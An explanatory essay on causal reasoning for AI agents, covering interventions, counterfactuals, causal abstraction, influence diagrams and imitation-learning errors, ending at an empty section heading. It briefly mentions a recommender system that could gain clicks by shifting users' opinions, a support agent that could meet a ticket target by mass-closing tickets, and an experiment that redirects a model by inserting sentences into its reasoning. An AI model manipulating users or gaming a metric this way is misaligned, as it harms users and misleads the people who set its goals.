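# Why causal reasoning matters for AI agents: action, reward, blame and usefulness

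## What do intervention, counterfactual and causal abstraction mean?

Causal reasoning works out whether one thing brings about another or the two only tend to occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl contributed most to its modern mathematical form, and researchers in fields such as economics and neuroscience use it to work out what a policy or a stimulus does. The same tools apply to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. In 2026 the term mostly refers to language models that use software tools over many steps.

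Suppose a software company uses an agent to handle support tickets. The agent reads a customer's message, looks things up, and either answers it alone or escalates the ticket to a human specialist. One day it answers alone, the answer doesn't work, and the customer cancels. The managers want to know what the agent did, whether it helps customers in general, and whether it was at fault here.

All of these are causal questions, even the one about what the agent did. The log of that ticket holds thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and a manager who picks out "it didn't escalate" as the thing that happened is already assuming that not escalating affected the outcome. Whether the agent helps depends on what would happen without it, and whether it was at fault depends on what would have happened to this one customer if it had escalated. An introductory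 essay, *Type and Token Causality*, separates general causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, from claims about a single event, such as that one man's smoking caused his tumour, and it treats blame as a matter of single events. The general claim doesn't settle the particular one, because escalation may help on average but might not have helped the customer who left.

### A model of the ticket queue

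A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, write it as four things: the noise variables U, the modelled variables V, the functions F that compute each member of V, and a probability distribution over U. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise, because the functions determine everything else once the noise values are set.

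The ticket queue needs three variables: whether the ticket is hard (H), whether the agent escalates it (E) and whether the customer's problem ends up solved (S). Half the tickets are hard. The remaining numbers, which are invented, are these:

| Ticket | Chance that the agent escalates | Chance of a solution if it escalates | Chance of a solution if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
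| Easy | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

We can turn the table into rules by giving each variable a noise term drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A hard ticket is solved if the outcome's noise term is below 0.5 when the agent escalates the ticket, or below 0.3 when the agent keeps it, and the other cases work the same way. The rule for E is the agent's policy, which determines how it picks an action from what it has observed. In this example, the policy is random.

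A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In this model, the arrows go from H to E, from H to S, and from E to S. Difficulty (H) is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

The table shows that escalation helps with both kinds of ticket, but it looks harmful to an analyst who has the log but no record of difficulty. Of the tickets the agent escalated, 80% were hard, so the share solved is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59. Of the tickets it kept, 20% were hard, so the share solved is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78.

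An intervention, written do(E = 1), sets a variable from outside. In the model this means deleting the rule for E, writing the constant 1 in its place and leaving every other rule and all the noise alone. The tickets stay half hard and half easy, because nothing about escalating a ticket makes it harder. So:

P(S = 1 | do(E = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

P(S = 1 | do(E = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60

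Escalating raises the chance of a solution by 12.5 percentage points, even though escalated tickets in the log were solved 19 percentage points less often than the others. The figures differ because conditioning on E = 1 selects the tickets that the agent chose to escalate, which are mostly hard, while intervening keeps the whole mix of easy and hard tickets.

Park and Lee describe a clinic where the reversal is more extreme. Physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. Recovery depends on age and slightly on treatment, and none of the oldest patients can recover on either. If 40% of all patients would recover when everyone gets the first treatment, and 30% when everyone gets the second, the recorded recovery rate would still be 0% on the first and 37.5% on the second.

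### Seeing, doing, imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about what tends to occur together, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions are about the effects of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

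More data of the same kind doesn't close the gaps between the levels. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) includes a proof that the distribution of observations never determines all the effects of interventions without added assumptions about the causal structure. A short note titled *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains the two usual ways to get from observations to the effects of interventions. One is a randomised trial. For a week, the company could decide by coin toss which tickets go to a specialist, which cuts the arrow from difficulty to escalation in the real queue. The other is to write down a causal graph and calculate the effects. If the log recorded difficulty, the analyst could get 0.725 and 0.60 from it without an experiment, by weighting the hard and easy rates equally as above. That calculation depends on difficulty being the only confounder. If the agent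 also tends to escalate angry customers, and angry customers are harder to satisfy, the answer is off by an amount that can't be worked out from the log.

The do-operator is an operation on a model, so someone has to establish whether a real-world act, such as pressing a particular button, corresponds to it and counts as an intervention on an agent.

### What would have happened to this ticket

The figure of 0.725 describes a new ticket drawn from the queue, so it is the wrong one for the customer who left on Tuesday. We already know that the agent kept that customer's ticket and the problem stayed unsolved. A counterfactual uses this information in three steps.

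1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Change the action, by replacing its rule with a constant.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

Suppose the managers know the ticket was hard. A hard ticket the agent keeps stays unsolved only if its noise term is 0.3 or more, so the term lies between 0.3 and 1. If the agent had escalated, the ticket would have been solved with any term below 0.5. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 makes up 0.2 of the remaining 0.7, so the probability that escalating would have solved the ticket is about 0.29.

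If the managers don't know the ticket's difficulty, the failure is evidence about it. Among kept and unsolved tickets, 7 in 11 are hard. The easy ones have a noise term of at least 0.9, and half of that range lies below 0.95. The probability that escalating would have solved the ticket is therefore 7/11 × 2/7 + 4/11 × 1/2 = 4/11, or about 0.36. This is half the figure for a fresh ticket, because a failure suggests both a hard ticket and bad luck, and escalating would have changed neither.

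*What is a counterfactual*, an elementary introduction, compares keeping the noise to replaying a game with the same roll of the die. This procedure is open to doubt because the model above assumes that one noise term governs the outcome whichever action the agent takes. Suppose instead that the specialist's luck and the agent's luck are separate noise terms. The numbers in the table and the results of every possible trial stay the same, but the agent's failure no longer carries any information about how the specialist would have done, and the counterfactual for the hard ticket rises from 0.29 to 0.5. Choosing between the two models therefore requires knowing how tickets actually get solved. That knowledge is often missing, which matters a good deal for blame.

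The same difficulty arises inside an agent that runs on a language model, because the model draws each token at random from a distribution it has computed. The simplest way to find out what the agent would have written if the customer had phrased the complaint differently is to run the model on the rephrased message. Beckers (2025) defends this approach in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. On this view each draw is pure chance, and the actual output gives no information about the output under another prompt.

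The rival view, held by Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, keeps the same randomness when the prompt changes. They describe sampling as adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate token and choosing the token with the highest total. To compute a counterfactual, they infer which random numbers are compatible with the observed text and reuse them with the changed prompt. The new text therefore tends to resemble the text the model actually produced. Beckers regards this bias as optional. It helps when comparing several models on few samples, but it hinders explanation, because explaining an output counterfactually means finding a small change to the prompt that alters the output a lot.

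Beckers has the stronger argument, at least on what the question means. Many sampling procedures give a model exactly the same token probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, and it's hard to see what would make one of them correct, short of inspecting the random number generator in use. But re-running the agent resamples only the agent's noise. The customer's patience on that Tuesday is also noise, and no one can draw it again, so a question about the outcome still needs all three steps.

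### When a summary counts as causal

A second problem with holding the noise fixed token by token is that it can preserve the token an agent chose but not what the choice meant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle. The token-level method always raises the probability of the token the agent really chose, here "2". In the jungle, option 2 means facing the lion, so the method makes that action more likely even though the agent hid from the bear.

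To fix this, they add a variable for what the action means in its context, in this case whether it is courageous. They infer the noise for that variable, work out its value in the jungle, and only then return to the options, where the two cautious ones become more probable. In tests on text games, short biographies and online comments, this kept the counterfactual actions closer in meaning to the real ones than the token-level method did. This is roughly what one would expect, because the summary variable carries the features being compared. It is harder to tell which summaries are legitimate.

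Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supplied a test. Start with a detailed model and a simpler one. A function τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and a function ω pairs each allowed intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

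τ(distribution of the detailed model under do(i)) = distribution of the simple model under do(ω(i)).

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose interventions give the same results as the matching interventions in a detailed one. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then intervening in the simpler model.

Total cholesterol is an example of a failed causal abstraction. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to change it. Some trials found that raising it did harm, and others found that it did good. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but change the risk in opposite directions. Because raising the total has no definite effect, a causal model that includes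 only the total cannot be a valid abstraction.

An agent's tool call is a summary of the same type. To escalate a ticket, the agent writes a string of perhaps forty tokens with the tool's name, the ticket number, a priority and a note for the specialist. Thousands of strings would escalate the ticket, and the model of the queue represents them all as E = 1. We apply the test by forcing one string in the detailed model and comparing how often the ticket is solved with how often it is solved under do(E = 1) in the summary. If the wording makes no difference to the outcome, the two rates match for every string and "the agent escalated" is a sound causal variable.

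Suppose the wording of the note does matter. Specialists solve 60% of hard tickets that arrive with a useful note and 20% of those that arrive with an empty one, and three quarters of the notes are useful. The average is still 0.5, as in the table, so an analyst would not notice the difference. But forcing an escalation gives 0.6 with a useful note and 0.2 with an empty one, while do(E = 1) allows only one value. Like total cholesterol, the variable combines things that have different effects. This can be fixed by splitting it in two or by restricting the claim to escalations with the usual mixture of notes.

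Under this definition, whether a summary is exact depends on the set of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples stop being exact with a larger set. They also require ω to preserve the order in which interventions build on one another. They show that without this condition, leaving the detailed system alone can correspond to intervening on the simple one.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that whether a simpler model works can depend on which interventions are allowed. In its election example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. A model with just the three group totals works well if interventions only change the advertisements. If someone can also set voter 3's ballot by hand, it is unclear which intervention on a group total would match.

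Beckers and Halpern argue that the 2017 definition is too permissive. Suppose that in one model a second switch copies the first, and in another the two switches are independent. If the first model allows only interventions on the first switch, and the second allows only interventions that set both switches alike, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though the first switch controls the second in only one of them. This is possible because ω can pair interventions that don't resemble each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ alone determine which interventions correspond, and they require every state of the simple model to correspond to at least one state of the detailed model. A follow-up, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), adopts the stricter notion and calls the older one "arguably too flexible".

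Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, computes each high-level variable from its own group, and ignores any variables left over. Tokens and tool calls fit this if a group is everything the agent writes in one turn. They fit less well if a group must be a fixed stretch of tokens, because the same call can begin at token 50 in one run and at token 900 in another. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every summary that passes the strong form of their test can take this grouped form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, so we probably can't expect such groups in every case.

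Requiring exactness may also be too strict. If a useful note raised the solution rate from 0.50 to 0.52, few people would stop using the word "escalated" because of it. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables can be more useful than an accurate one with many. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) reports that engineers have since used this family of definitions to explain neural networks and to replace complex simulations with models that take less computation.

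### Adding decisions and goals

A plain causal graph treats escalation like any other variable with a rule and doesn't mark it as an agent's choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three types of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

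In this notation, the ticket queue has a circle for difficulty, a rectangle for escalation and a diamond for the solution. A dashed arrow, the information link, runs from the circle to the rectangle. Solid arrows run from both the circle and the rectangle to the diamond. The rectangle has no rule until the agent's policy supplies one. With that policy, and the functions and noise for the other nodes, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

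Leaving the rule blank lets us work out which policy best serves the goal. Suppose each escalation subtracts a tenth of the value of a solved ticket. Escalating every ticket is then worth 0.725 − 0.1 = 0.625 per ticket, escalating none is worth 0.60, and escalating only the hard ones is worth 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. An agent that couldn't see the difficulty could get at most 0.625, so removing the dashed arrow would lower the best attainable utility by 0.025 per ticket. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material when removing its link lowers the best attainable utility.

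In the running example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, and a second path runs from posts to the user's opinions and then to clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks through the direct arrow, but it could also get them by changing the user's opinions.

### The thesis

These definitions let us state a thesis precisely enough to test it: action, reward, blame and usefulness are high-level causal summaries of low-level events. The low-level events are the tokens of a run and the responses of tools and people. A run is one complete recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions, with its outcome. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who write as the Causal Incentives Working Group, hold a similar but broader view, that influence, intention, harm and agency itself all depend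 on causal notions.

The thesis can fail in at least two ways. First, there may be no summary of the tokens behind one of these words that passes the test, even approximately, so the word has the same problem as total cholesterol. Second, people may keep using the word, with good reason, when the causal claim is plainly false. For example, a company may hold someone responsible for an outcome they could not have changed.

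## Why is an agent's action an intervention?

An agent's policy computes each action from what the agent has observed, so the action isn't set from outside and doesn't obviously count as an intervention. In the ticket log, this dependence made escalation look harmful. Yet the agent that chose which tickets to escalate could have learned the true effect of escalation from the same tickets.

The difference is that the agent saw how hard each ticket was. Its choice depended only on its observations and on the random draw by which the policy picks an action, and that draw affects the outcome only through the action. So among cases in which the agent observed exactly the same things, chance alone determined which action it took, and those cases amount to a small randomised trial.

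### Learning from one's own actions

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) make this a general claim about reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward (a number the training process assigns to behaviour). An online learner acts and learns from the results, while an offline learner learns from a fixed set of records, often from someone else. Schulte and Poupart argue that an online learner needs no causal graph, because the conditional probabilities it estimates from its own experience are already the probabilities under intervention.

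Part of the argument is about time. A reward comes after the action and so can't have caused it, which leaves a common cause as the only source of a misleading correlation. The rest is about access. If the learner observes all the direct causes of its own action, it can hold any common cause fixed. Let A be the action, Y the outcome, and X a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of A. Then:

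P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

A causal graph gives the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Intervening on A deletes A's factor. If x fixes the direct causes of A, that factor is the same number in every term, so it also cancels when we compute the conditional probability, and conditioning on A gives the same result as intervening on it. The agent has to take the action sometimes in situation x, since otherwise it has no data on that action there.

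In the paper's hockey example, a player is healthy or injured, close to the goal or far from it, and faces a goalie who is healthy or injured, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and a shot goes in only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is injured. A player who learns from their own shots knows their own health. For a healthy player close to the goal, the chance of scoring is 1/2 whether we condition on the shot or intervene to make the player shoot.

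A coach who studies recordings sees the position and the shot but not the player's health. Half of the recorded close-range shots go in. If the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will go in, because half of those players are injured. A shot is evidence of good health only when the player chooses to take it.

Schulte and Poupart describe the same problem for a self-driving car that learns from drone footage of human drivers. The drivers brake when they see the tail light of the car in front, but the footage records only where the cars are, not their tail lights. The learner is therefore missing a variable that affected both whether the drivers braked and whether they crashed.

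Records of other people's behaviour aren't misleading, though, when the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned rely on the same observations. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned from recorded games by Go masters in an early phase of its training, and in Go the whole position is visible on the board. A support log would also meet this condition if it held everything the human staff knew when they decided. Few logs are that complete, because staff remember earlier calls and talk to colleagues.

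Even online, the argument covers only questions asked before the result is known, such as "what if I had shot instead of passing?" Answering a question that takes the result into account, such as "I failed to score, so what if I had shot?", requires the three-step counterfactual calculation and a model to run it on.

For an agent built on a language model, the premise about access is plausible. The model computes the probability of each token from the text in its context, so that text and the random draws account for everything it writes. But the premise holds only if the training records keep that text. If they summarize a long context or omit the agent's intermediate reasoning, the learner lacks some of the information behind its own earlier actions, just as the coach lacks some of the information behind the player's.

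### Copying the wrong cue

The coach's records contain too little information, but extra information can also mislead an imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that learns to predict the driver's actions from video that includes the dashboard can do well by predicting braking whenever the light is on. When the program drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it has no reason to start braking, and it would drive better if the light were covered.

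In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) built a small test for errors of this type. An agent walks through a T-shaped maze, with a floor of grass or sand, to collect a pill at the left or right end. One agent trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. A second agent trained on all four combinations. Both agents collected the pill in the first agent's familiar mazes, so watching them there couldn't reveal whether either was following the pill or the floor. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor, and changed the floor at random without moving the pill. The two agents behaved very differently under these interventions.

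Both agents had learned by reinforcement from their own actions. This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart, because "going left on sand brings a reward" was a true causal claim in every maze the first agent had met. Through online learning, an agent learns the effect of an action given what it observes, in the environment where it learned, but not which part of the observation the effect depends on, which matters when someone changes the maze.

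### A model that treats its own output as evidence

A different error appears when a model that has learned to predict an expert acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows which box holds it and always opens that one. We train a model on many recorded games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

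The model predicts faultlessly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it draws a box at random from its own prediction and gets box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it computes:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

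The agent would have been just as certain that the prize was in box 2 if it had opened that one instead. The real chance that the prize is in the box it opened is 0.5. The calculation assumes that box 1 is opened only when the prize is there, which is true of the expert but not of a random draw. Ortega and colleagues call this mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

The cure is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. This cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so that the choice says nothing about the location:

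P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2

Only what the model finds in the box should then change its estimate. Whether this fix is right depends on which way causation runs between the choice and the prize's location. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the player picked, opening box 1 would determine where the prize is, and the model would be right to be certain. If the model could see the prize's location before choosing, conditioning and intervening would give the same estimate, as in the hockey player's case.

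Experience often can't correct the error, even over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues test a choice among five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss is three times as likely if machine 3 isn't the best. But the imitator also treats its choice as an expert's, and an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to each other machine, and raise its probability of being the best from 0.20 to 0.33. If the imitator instead treats its choice as an intervention, that probability falls to about 0.08.

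They show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own choices, two of the three runs settled on the wrong machine. In one of them, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five. When it treated its choices as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best machine. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. A model that conditions on its own choices counts each choice as evidence for the machine it chose, and no single loss can outweigh that evidence.

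### Do language-model agents make this error?

A language model's input includes its own earlier output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". When the model predicts the next token, its input includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. Most people who wrote such statements in its training data knew who the author was, so the model may continue as if its guess were known to be correct.

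Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the other evidence is strong. If a coding agent runs its tests after every change, the results soon outweigh a bad guess. The danger is greatest when the input is ambiguous and the agent can't look anything up.

Direct measurements on current agents seem scarce. The closest evidence comes from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which interrupted a model's written reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence in the model's own voice. In one version, the sentence said that a second look at the grid had shown the runner-up action to be correct. The model then had to pick an action at once.

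The main analysis covers the 201 cases in which the added sentence named a different action from the one the model originally took. The model switched every time when it had given its original action a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. The researchers also tried a similar sentence that named no action and one that supported the model's original choice. They concluded that the content of the sentence mattered more than the fact that text was added.

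So a single sentence with no new information about the grid can redirect an agent, as long as it appears within the agent's own reasoning. Self-delusion requires this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that self-delusion occurred. The researchers wrote the sentence, and it is worded as the report of a check. If the model's checks are usually accurate, it is sensible for the model to give weight to one. A proper test would compare how much an agent relies on its own unsupported guess with how much it relies on the same words from an informed source.

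In principle, training can remove the error. Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the agent predicts what the expert will do, draws its own action from that prediction and continues from that action. Training scores the prediction against what the expert would have done at that point. This makes the agent an online learner. In the box example, it opens many boxes at random, finds a prize in half of them, and learns to predict a prize with probability 0.5 after its own choices.

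This requires an expert who is available during training, and recordings can't replace one. When the agent samples an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Using the rest of another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because the expert in that game may have known something different. More recordings don't solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning to act from demonstrations alone requires added assumptions about what the expert knew, and in 2021 they considered it an open problem how to build these into training.

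The agent must also tell its own words from other people's. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a symbol the agent produced as different from the same symbol received from outside. Three binary symbols can form 8 histories, or 64 if each symbol can come from either source. Chat systems already mark who wrote each turn, so a model has the information it needs, but whether it uses that information correctly depends on its training.

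### Which act carries out which intervention?

So far we have assumed that we know which variable an action sets. That assumption is uncontroversial in the example with two boxes, but it fails for total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) puts invented numbers on this example, which comes from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, and a heart disease score is on average twice the LDL level minus the HDL level. In the records, people whose total cholesterol is one unit higher score half a unit higher on average. A diet that raises LDL by one unit raises the total by one and the score by two. A diet that raises HDL by one unit also raises the total by one, but it lowers the score by one. Both diets seem to be the same intervention on the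 total, yet neither raises the score by the half unit one would expect from the records.

Instructions to an agent can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the managers tell the support agent to get the number of open tickets below 100. It can solve tickets, merge duplicates, or close every ticket whose owner hasn't written for a week. Each brings the number below 100, but customers will react very differently to them.

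The problem also arises in experiments on language models. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, a researcher who wants to make a model more honest could train it on human ratings or on feedback derived from a written set of principles. Researchers have no shared convention for deciding whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

Mathematically, an intervention on a variable is defined as a change to that variable that leaves the rest of the system's rules alone. Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue to show what happens when people use this definition to decide whether a real act is an intervention.

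Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he doesn't know which affects the other. Sofia is certain that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar forces B to equal 5, A will keep varying as before. Omar tries something, but B still varies, so Sofia fairly asks him to try again. On his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies as before, and Sofia declares her model confirmed.

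Sofia will accept an act as an intervention on B only if A stays the same, but whether A stays the same is what she was supposed to be predicting. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that model in the same way, and then no result could refute either model. With Omar's figures, the model in which B causes A predicts that forcing B to 5 will move the average of A from 0 to 2.5. When the average stays at 0, its defender can say that Omar must have interfered with A.

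### Four reasonable conditions

A better rule for matching acts with interventions might avoid this. Jørgensen and colleagues list some conditions that such a rule ought to meet. They take one for granted, which they call D0: the act must make the targeted variables behave as the intervention prescribes. The other four are:

- D1: If an act has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
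- D2: An act can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an act counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- D4: If an act creates a dependence between variables that the graph rules out, it doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets D1 to D4 is Sofia's rule, at least for acts that change anything in the data. Suppose the rule counts some act as intervention d. By D4, the results of the act fit the graph, so the model contains some intervention b, perhaps a complicated one on every variable at once, that predicts these results exactly. If we add b to the list of interventions under consideration, the act counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, b and d must then predict the same results, so d correctly predicted what happened.

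Under such a rule, the model correctly predicts the results of every act that counts as an intervention, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive data. That includes the cholesterol model. Raising LDL alone no longer counts as an intervention on the total, but raising LDL and HDL by half a unit each does, and the score then rises by half a unit, as the model predicts.

To let experiments count against a model, we have to give up at least one condition. The main options that Jørgensen and colleagues examine are these:

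| Rule | Gives up | What can refute a model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only interventions that cut the targeted variables off from their usual causes | D1 | An act that cuts off some variables and partly changes the rules for others | A sensible model fails if such an act is possible |
| Match an act to an intervention by the targeted variables, whatever happens to the rest | D2 | An act that changes the rules for several variables at once | The same, and the rule can favour an arrow that points the wrong way |
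| As in the previous row, but count only the simplest such act | D1 and D2 | A wrong prediction for the simplest act | Someone has to define "simplest" without using the model |
| Allow acts that create new dependencies | D4 | An act that creates a dependence the graph excludes | A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can never fail |

They also construct a rule that gives up only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful in itself. Either of the first two rules in the table refutes the model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. The second also refutes the model with the arrow reversed, so those two variables have no valid causal model. That seems right for total cholesterol, but the same strictness also rules out many useful models once the list of possible acts is long enough.

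Counting only the simplest act is closest to what experimenters do. Suppose a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some take up exercise to compensate. Most of us would say these people did more than take up smoking, because smoking without the added exercise would have been simpler. But the simplest act isn't always obvious. Jørgensen and colleagues describe six squares, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand squares carry a reward and the third carries a penalty, so a model gives going left a two-in-three chance of a reward. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any of the three squares at random, the model is right. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the walker always lands on the square with the penalty, and the model is wrong.

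Jørgensen and colleagues accept that working sciences get by despite this result, because protocols and shared habits settle which acts count as interventions. They doubt that those habits extend to newer cases, such as a language model that proposes an experiment, has a human scientist carry it out, and then judges whether a causal model has failed. It is therefore sensible to write down what the act will be before anyone sees the outcome.

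An intervention is easier to specify exactly for a software agent than in a study of diets. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that can rewind a run to any step, change something there and let the run continue. An engineer could similarly force one exact tool call and record what follows. The result would apply to that call, but a claim about "escalating" in general would still depend on which calls the word covers and how often each occurs.

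The same restriction applies to what an agent learns from its own actions. The result about online learning holds for the exact action the agent writes. If the learner records many different messages as "answered the customer", it learns the effect of the mixture it sent. Further training may change that mixture, and the old estimate can then be wrong even though the customers have not changed.

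## Does an agent need a causal model to act well?

The maze-running agent that followed the floor instead of the pill collected every pill until someone changed the mazes. In a fixed setting, an agent can act well from a good habit without knowing why the habit works. Any argument that it needs a causal model has to be about changes in the setting or the goal.

The idea that control requires a model dates back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. The proof shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible follows a non-random policy, and Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model. By that definition, a device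 that does the same thing in every state could qualify as a model.

### Doing well under every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result much closer to the claim that an agent needs a causal model to act well. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision doesn't change the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. They also assume that no single policy is best in every version of the environment, since otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about it.

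Someone then changes the environment through local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture picks among such interventions at random with stated probabilities. The theorem covers every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including those the agent can't see. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no practice in the new setting. Knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told what has changed needs at least the same knowledge.

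Regret is the gap between the best attainable expected utility and the agent's own expected utility. If the agent has zero regret under every shift, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the worst-case error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute policies with low regret under these shifts.

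The theorem allows for rare exceptions, which require an exact coincidence in the numbers. For example, if a variable changes only how widely the utility varies and never its average, no shift in that variable affects the best decision, so the agent can ignore it.

### Reading a probability off a switch

An example shows how behaviour can reveal so much. Suppose we pay an agent 1 for guessing correctly whether a hidden variable X is 1, and nothing for a wrong guess. We announce that with probability q we will force X to 0, and that otherwise we will leave it alone. X then equals 1 with probability (1 − q) × P(X = 1), and the agent should guess 1 for as long as this exceeds one half. We raise q slowly from zero and see the agent switch its guess at q = 0.375. At that point the two guesses are equally good, so:

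0.625 × P(X = 1) = 0.5, which gives P(X = 1) = 0.8

The agent never stated a probability, and we never saw X.

To test for an arrow from Y to X, we add the variable Y and run the procedure twice, once with Y held at 1 and once with Y held at 0. Suppose the agent switches at 0.375 when Y is 1 and at about 0.167 when Y is 0. Then P(X = 1) is 0.8 with Y set to 1 and 0.6 with Y set to 0. Since we set Y ourselves, no common cause can explain the difference, so Y affects X. If X and Y were correlated only because X affects Y, the agent would switch at the same point both times.

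The proof works backwards from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, and so on up the graph. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* presents the same induction as an intuition, saying that to keep control of the utility under disturbances, an agent has to take into account whatever influences the utility, and then whatever influences those things.

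Regret makes our estimate of P(X = 1) less precise. Near the switching point, a wrong guess lowers the expected reward only slightly, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch a bit early or late. If it switches at 0.375, we learn only that P(X = 1) is between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the regret doubles the width of that range. If Y changes the probability of X by only 0.02, we can't tell from these guesses that the arrow from Y to X exists.

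### Goals that take many steps

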